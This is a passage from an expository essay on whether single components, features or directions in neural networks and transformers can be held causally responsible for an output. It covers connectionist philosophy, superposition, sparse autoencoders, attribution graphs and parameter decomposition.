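Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, usually without thinking about it, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the input. A person also has many beliefs at once, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

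This is a good objection to the claim that activation patterns are standing beliefs, but it doesn't affect claims about the cause of one output. A cause only has to last long enough to have its effect, just as Suzy's throw was over as soon as the bottle broke. Egan likewise says that a network's connection strengths and learning history may explain its standing beliefs, while its current activations may explain the beliefs affecting its behaviour now. In a transformer, the weights would store the fact about France, and the cause of a particular output of "Paris" would be a vector those weights produced on that prompt.

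A network may have only one pattern at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of several feature directions. The critics' proposal still doesn't identify a single responsible neuron, because the pattern covers the whole hidden layer.

The critics then suggested that a standing belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions are inseparable in a distributed network, so nobody can say that one was active in an inference while another was not. But the dispositions in the matrix memory are separable, since subtracting one term removes one disposition. Ramsey and colleagues' answer therefore depends on the same unsettled question of whether a trained network has a hidden code.

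### Causes without separate parts

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that a belief can be a cause even if no separate part of the network corresponds to it. Stich describes Clark's test, the but-for test applied to beliefs, in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Suppose someone sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. The belief that there has been a crash passes the test, but the belief that cats have fur does not. The test works the same way however the brain stores the two beliefs.

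Stich objects that the test gives the wrong result for Clouseau. Suppose only the belief about the train led him to his conclusion. If he had lacked that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train then fails the test even though it was the cause. This is preemption in the sense used earlier, with the belief about the hotel as the backup, though Stich calls it overdetermination.

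Halpern's definition would give the right result in this case. If we hold the hotel belief in its dormant state and remove the train belief, Clouseau no longer concludes that the butler is lying. But this requires holding one belief fixed while removing another, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that distributed networks allow it. So Clark can't borrow Halpern's solution without first showing that the beliefs are separable in some way. Researchers who study components avoid this problem because they can freeze a backup head at its output from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did.

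Clark later gave up the causal claim. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark's *Associative Engines* denies that everyday psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark's *Dealing in Futures* argues that ascribing a belief to a person is a comment on their overall skills and knowledge, whose inner basis may be scattered. His *Beyond Eliminativism* adds that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically. These arguments may justify keeping the notion of belief, but they don't help identify what caused a particular output. We can know that a model has the skills of something that knows French geography without knowing which parts produced "Paris".

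Egan's reply is more useful here because it keeps the causal claim. Egan accepts that distributed networks lack separate parts for individual propositions, but argues that this doesn't show that a proposition's representation has no causal role. A pattern over a thousand neurons can still have effects. To rule out a causal role, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations do nothing in the network, and they don't attempt to.

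Egan also argues that a cause need not count as a unit in a lower-level science. Molecular geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they can be right even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a feature could be one cause in a description of the model's features and a large, arbitrary-looking collection of activations in a description of its neurons.

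The gene example is persuasive partly because geneticists can identify the gene independently, by its position and inheritance. A researcher who calls a pattern of activations "the France feature" also needs independent evidence that the pattern is a single unit, such as the answer changing predictably when only the pattern changes. Otherwise any collection of neurons that affects the answer could count as a single cause.

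Jackson and Pettit discuss the connectionist argument in *Causation in the Philosophy of Mind*, first published in 1990, along with other disputes about how mental states can be causes. They are known for program explanation, in which a property explains an effect by ensuring that some lower-level cause will produce it. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, the impact of a particular molecule starts the crack. The water's temperature explains the crack because it made it nearly certain that some molecule would strike hard enough.

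A strongly active direction in the residual stream might be the single explanation for an answer. Suppose any of several late heads can read the direction and write "Paris". The direction is then a reasonable explanation for why the model output "Paris", whichever head did most of the writing in this run. This is consistent with the finding that no single head was needed, because that finding is about the heads and not the direction they read.

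Stich also came to doubt the last step of the original argument. He wrote in *Do True Believers Exist?* that even if everyday psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, beliefs may still exist, since people can be wrong about things that exist. The claim that a network has no separable causes doesn't depend on that step.

### The same debate about language models

Recent philosophical work on these questions mostly asks whether language models have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that the models satisfy key conditions of each of several philosophical theories of representation. Their argument supports the view that language models have internal representations, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher can separate one representation from the rest, because a representation can be spread over many neurons and mixed with others.

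*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a gap that affects the older argument. Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features that mostly correspond to concepts, such as *Australia* and *hot*, while a belief has a whole proposition as its content, such as *Australia is hot*. Some further mechanism has to combine the concepts. If a vector were just the sum of the directions for *Australia*, *hot*, *Norway* and *cold*, it would be the same whether the text called Australia hot and Norway cold or the other way round. A researcher could correctly identify all four features and still not know which proposition the model had represented.

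Separable features would answer only part of the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They would show that distributed networks can contain discrete, meaningful causes, but the argument was about stored propositions. The partial answer may be enough for finding a responsible part, because a feature for *France* can be the cause of "Paris" without being a belief about France.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. According to Stich's 1994 review, Davies thought that having a concept requires a common mechanism behind its many uses, and worried that some connectionist networks lack one. This requirement is stricter than causing one answer. A neuron might be needed for "Paris" on one prompt but play no part when the model uses its knowledge of Paris elsewhere. It would then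 be a cause of that answer without being the mechanism behind the concept.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match features, directions or circuits to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour instead. Their objection is to labelling components in this way, so a researcher can still show that changing a direction changes the answer without calling it a belief or saying what it means.

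### A neuron that fires on interference alone

Superposition can leave an output with no single responsible feature. Suppose a neuron reads the direction for French text and fires when the reading is above 0.75. The text is in English, so the French feature is zero. But ten other features are active, each with value 1, and each of their directions overlaps with the French direction by 0.1. The reading is

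10 × 0.1 = 1

which is exactly what French text would produce by itself. The neuron fires, and later layers treat the text as French.

No single feature was necessary, because the neuron still fires when any one of the ten is removed, which leaves a reading of 0.9. It also fires when two are removed, at 0.8. Removing a third lowers the reading to 0.7, which is below the threshold. The firing therefore depends on a given feature only after two others are removed, so each feature has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Under Halpern's definition, any three of the ten features together form a cause, which makes 120 causes, and no feature is a cause by itself. No single feature was sufficient either, since it takes eight to make the neuron fire.

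This is the kind of failure Smolensky described. The model has made a mistake, yet all ten features may describe the text accurately, and none of them relates to French. A researcher looking for one feature that caused the neuron's error will not find it.

A neuron's firing can lack a single cause even without superposition. Suppose instead that the ten features are at right angles to one another, and the neuron adds them up with a weight of 0.1 each because each is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The arithmetic and the degrees of responsibility are the same as before. But here each feature contributes because it is evidence for the conclusion, whereas under superposition the contributions are accidents of how the features overlap in the space.

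Interference can also have a single necessary cause. If one feature overlaps with the French direction by 0.4 and six others by 0.1 each, the reading is again 1, but removing the first feature lowers it to 0.6, and the neuron does not fire. With ten equal overlaps and a threshold of 0.95, every feature is necessary, so there are ten causes instead of none. The number of necessary causes depends on how evenly the overlaps are distributed and how far the reading exceeds the threshold.

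Nobody can yet count how often this happens in a real model, because that would require a reliable list of the model's features. The example assumes that all ten overlaps have the same sign. If each were equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, at least nine would have to be positive for the neuron to fire, which happens about 1% of the time. Overlaps can also be much smaller in a wide residual stream, and at 0.02 each, it would take 38 active features, all pushing the same way. Such errors also make predictions worse, so training favors weights that reduce them. But a language model has very many neurons and processes very many tokens, so even rare cases could occur regularly.

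Even in this example, a single component may be responsible. The neuron that fired is one component, and if no backup replaces it, removing it removes the error. Earlier in the network, the answer depends on what wrote the ten features. If one MLP block added all of them, removing that block brings the reading from 1 to 0, so the block was necessary even though no single feature was. If ten heads added one feature each, removing any one head would not have stopped the neuron from firing.

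## Features and directions as the responsible units

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units to hold responsible for a transformer's output. Engineers chose them when they designed the architecture, and training does not force each one to serve a single function. Several research groups therefore try to recover the features from superposition first and then look for the ones that produced the output.

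Saying that a feature for Texas made the model answer "Austin" identifies a single cause and explains the answer, whereas a claim about neuron 4,117 wouldn't explain it. A feature spread over a thousand neurons could still be one cause, as Egan argued for patterns in general. But the Texas explanation holds only if the model uses the feature and the feature isn't an artifact of the method used to recover it.

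### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers call a sparse autoencoder's learned list of directions a dictionary, and its entries features or latents. "Latent" is the safer word, because a learned unit may not match any feature that the network has. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes an activation for each latent,

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

and the decoder adds up the latents' directions d_i, each scaled by its activation:

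x′ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the activation of every latent, so most latents stay at zero on any one token. It includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making activations small and directions long. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts.

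"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. That is good evidence that the latent matches something in the model, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents capture the model's computations.

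An autoencoder describes a vector without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder does more, because it receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)
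y′_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l is the list of latent activations there, and y′_l is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖d_i‖a_i) for each latent, where d_i joins the directions that latent i writes to the different layers. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty is closer to a count of the active latents than to a sum of their strengths.

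Substituting the predictions for the real MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate this figure.

### From latents to an attribution graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each block's prediction error back in, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the run. The corrected model then gives the original output exactly. With everything else frozen, the input to a latent t is a plain sum over the earlier latents s, the prompt's embeddings and the errors:

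input to t = sum over s of a_s w_(s→t)

Each product is an edge in the attribution graph, and the edges into the logits are direct contributions of the kind discussed earlier. The weight w_(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from s to t, including paths through attention heads.

The match is exact by construction, so it doesn't show that the original model works the same way. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph also shows which information moved between positions but not why it moved.

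The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group them by hand into "supernodes" of latents with related meanings.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, using 30 million latents. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might take two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

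The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the two-step route, latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas latents promote the "say Austin" latents, which raise the logit of "Austin". The other route is a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

They then tested the graph by intervening in the original model:

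| Intervention | Effect on other latents | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" hardly changes | |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | | Words that aren't capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | | "Sacramento" |

The California latents came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the most impressive result because the model applied "capital of" to a state that the prompt never mentioned. This is good evidence that the Texas group represents the state and that later steps use that representation.

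Which group is responsible for "Austin" depends on the alternative answer it is compared with. The Texas group explains why the model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento", while the "capital" groups explain why it named a capital at all. None of these groups is a single latent or a single neuron.

The tests don't establish that the Texas group was needed. To inhibit a group, Lindsey and colleagues set its latents to a negative multiple of their original activations. These activations are never negative in a normal run, so this pushes harder than removing the group would, like the large reversals needed to overturn the verdict neurons. The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" might make the Texas group unnecessary. Suppose "say Austin" needs an input of 3 to become active and gets 3 from Texas, 2 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from Dallas. Without the Texas latents, it would still receive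 3. The real edge weights might not allow this, but we could find out only by setting the group's latents to zero instead of reversing them.

The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. It holds layers at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that point must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

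"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does. So the Dallas graph shows that a feature-level account of an answer is possible, but it isn't evidence that most answers have one.

Later work makes the two-step account more convincing. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer. Their paper argues that circuits are sparse in terms of ordinary neurons, so the two steps don't seem to be a product of transcoders. The result also weakens the case against neurons as candidates for responsibility. *ADAG* automates the slowest part of the work. For a set of questions about capitals, its pipeline traces the graph, sorts the nodes into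 64 groups and writes a description of each group. This removes some of the researchers' freedom to choose groups that fit their explanation, though someone still has to choose the number of groups.

### A direction is not a component

Suppose one direction d, of length 1, determines whether a model classifies a film review as positive. Deleting the direction means replacing the residual stream vector h with h − (d · h)d, which removes every component's contribution along d at once. If ten heads each add 0.3 to d · h, this lowers it from 3 to 0 and may change the classification, while deleting any one head lowers it only to 2.7. The direction determines the classification, but ten heads write to it, much like the direction that twenty heads share in Qwen3-4B. Many heads and neurons can also read one direction and pass the information on.

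Attribution graphs tend to hide how many components contributed to an output. A cross-layer latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer, so a single "Texas" node may represent computation that several MLP blocks did in the original model. A single arrow may likewise combine paths through many attention heads. A graph with one node in the middle is therefore not evidence that one component produced the answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it makes graphs simpler, which is probably true when the goal is to explain an answer.

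*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traces how latents affect one another across layers. The study placed a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, set one latent at a time to zero, and measured the effect on the next layer's latents. On the prompt "Copyright (C", it found chains of latents whose meaning stayed the same from layer to layer: one for being inside parentheses, two for words that start with C, and one for acronyms. A C-word chain increased the activation of two latents in the last layer, while the acronym chain decreased it, so even a single direction can be subject to opposing influences.

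The chain for parentheses also mattered on a prompt about the programming language Lisp. Deleting it reduced the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42.2% to almost nothing, while deleting an arbitrary chain of equal length reduced it by only 3 percentage points. On a prompt ending in "a new report from C", deleting either of the C-word chains removed the whole 14.9% probability of the leading continuation, "NET", but so did deleting arbitrary latents at the same layers, so the effect was not specific to those chains.

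When the study kept only the latents in the chains and deleted all the others, the output became meaningless. So a chain can be necessary for an answer but far from sufficient. Finding a chain also does not show which component started it. The study suggests that attention layers wrote these directions, because the chains had no strong link to the embedding, but it did not test this separately.

### Whether the units are real

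An autoencoder's training loss can create units that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model represents "France" and "Paris" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and text about Paris activates both at value 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ on such text. If it has a spare latent, it can use a merged direction halfway between the two, which reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of √2 and reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "France" latent is then inactive on text about Paris.

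This is a simple case of feature absorption. Someone who deletes the "France" latent on a prompt about Paris will find no effect and may conclude that the model did not use the country, when the merged latent contained that information. Feature splitting, as in the earlier "scientist" example, causes a related problem because it divides a single cause into several without any change in the model.

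The result also depends on chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If a latent appears in one training run but not in the next, its absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether autoencoders recover the true features in artificial data, where those features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, made about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions; one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 (a cosine of at least 0.8). The fourth kind, TopK, which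 directly limits the number of active latents, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

This test is hard, with 32 features per dimension, and nobody knows the ratio in a real model. But it shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence of having found the right features. TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the failure isn't inevitable.

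Nobody knows the true features of a real model like Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly untrained ones. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights did, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. The scores below come from slightly different settings, but those within each row are comparable.

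| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The middle row most weakens the claim that the autoencoder finds the model's own features. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, so finding a latent for sentiment doesn't show that the autoencoder recovered the feature the model uses. The trained version does clearly better in the other two rows.

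The headline result comes from a third version, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It scored 0.79 on variance explained and about the same as the trained version on the remaining tests, including how well a language model could describe its latents. This does not prove that learning the directions hardly matters, because the restriction is loose. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point u and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular target t, because 0.8u + 0.6t has length 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these latents could learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions are a better test of whether learning matters, and they support the more moderate conclusion that standard scores overstate what autoencoders have learned.

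Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and they didn't test transcoders. Defenders of attribution graphs can add that the Texas swap produced a specific predicted answer, "Sacramento", in the original model. This is stronger evidence than a high average score, but the editing results for random directions show that successful interventions don't prove the units are right either.

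### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with the units fixed, the evidence may fit more than one account of how they produce an answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested each candidate circuit by removing everything outside it, and 85 circuits still gave perfect answers. They then found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

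The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can pass this test easily. A circuit in a language model has to work on thousands of prompts, which should rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Oskin had similar results in language models, sometimes finding two sufficient sets with no components in common.

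One pragmatic reply is that an explanation is adequate if it lets researchers predict and control a model, even if other explanations exist. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it means giving up the claim that the circuit in question, rather than a rival, was responsible.

A better reply is that there is still a definite fact about what happened in a given run, even if many circuits are each enough to produce the answer. The whole network ran, every component had a definite output, and each component's direct contribution is fixed once we choose the rival answer. The 85 circuits do show that we can't conclude that certain parts produced the answer just because they can produce it alone.

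The choice of scoring method also adds ambiguity in full-size models. Li and Subramani built the task circuits described earlier from the top-scoring 10% of parts on each of 1,000 examples, and tested the circuits on 200 new examples. Heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples but weren't specific to a task, while neurons were task-specific but rarely recurred.

They repeated the whole procedure with two scoring methods, both meant to approximate the effect of patching. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). Under one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So changing the scoring method could alter the circuit more than changing the task did.

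In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B by Li and Subramani, latents from public sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons at isolating a task. If polysemantic neurons were the problem, these recovered features should have done better. Deleting a task's own latents reduced its accuracy more than deleting another task's latents did, by 28.3% of the baseline. The corresponding difference for neurons was 29.7%. The latents also recurred across examples only slightly more often than neurons did.

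Low recurrence of features matters less when explaining a single answer than when explaining a whole task. Questions about the capitals of France and Japan ought to involve different features, and a feature can be responsible for "Paris" without playing any part in "Tokyo". Li and Subramani also suggest that the sharing of heads and blocks may be a sign of good design, since a model that reuses general-purpose parts may generalise better. Both points are fair, but heads and blocks still do too many things, and features recur too rarely, to stand for "how the model does the task".

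### Training for concentration

If ordinary models spread each computation over many parts, developers could try to train models that don't. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

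They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one, replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages. When a sparse and a dense model had equal prediction error on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Part of that difference comes from measuring size mainly by the number of edges, which are nonzero weights between two parts of the circuit, because almost all weights in a dense model are nonzero.

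One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the last position.
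3. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

This is about as concentrated as a computation in a transformer gets, yet the answer still depends on more than one component. One head writes it, but one neuron affects where that head attends and another affects what it copies. A researcher can name the head as the component that wrote the answer, but there are at least three candidates for the component that was needed to produce it.

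Gao and colleagues have better evidence for these circuits than most circuit studies have for theirs. Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting them severely damaged it. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did, even in the full model without pruning.

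Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The sparse models show that a transformer can do these tasks with a handful of parts, but their training forced them to use so few, so the results offer only limited insight into ordinary, dense models. The strongest hint that dense models work similarly is that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average bracket signals too. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations,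 but they call these results preliminary.

A follow-up on such models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), concludes that a substantial share of the nonzero weights are individually interpretable. The share was far lower in dense models, including Pythia-70M. We would expect this gap if training, rather than the task, determines how concentrated a computation is.

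### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for separable parts in a model that has already been trained. It treats each weight matrix as a sum of simple terms,

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

where each term reads one direction and writes another. This has the same form as the matrix that stored two facts in shared weights, so the method is in effect a search for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

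*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) showed that an early version of the method could recover known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The training procedure looks for terms that add up to the original weights and tries to make as few of them as possible necessary on any one input. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded terms in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To enforce this, the procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

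That is much stricter than removing everything outside a circuit once, as Méloux and colleagues did. It also covers attention, the main gap in attribution graphs. Most terms in the attention layers spanned several heads. In one layer, a term that responds to verbs such as "is" works with another term to detect phrases like "it is". The detector is a plausible single unit, but no single head contains it. Someone who deleted heads one by one would see several partial effects and might conclude that the computation has no separable parts.

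Bushnaq and colleagues also used the terms to manually edit how the model predicts emotions, and the edit worked as intended. They report less feature splitting than in transcoders. These results come from one very small model, but they are the best evidence so far that an ordinary language model contains units that are both distributed and separable.

The method doesn't solve the problem of redundant causes. In the overdetermination network, either neuron alone is enough to produce the output. If we keep the first at 1, the output stays at 1 whether the second is present, absent or halfway in between. The second neuron passes the same test, so a search for the smallest sufficient set can choose either one. In the preemption network, the search could keep the backup's signal and discard the component that produced the answer. A decomposition identifies parts that are enough for an output,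 but deciding which of them caused it still takes a test with the others held fixed.

The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* would also have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position of every prompt, according to a comment published with the paper's announcement. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that fully decomposing a large model would take vast amounts of computing power. Their version needs less because it recovers only the terms that handle chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all term. This suits questions about a particular answer, since a researcher who wants to know what produced "Austin" doesn't need a list of everything else the model can do.
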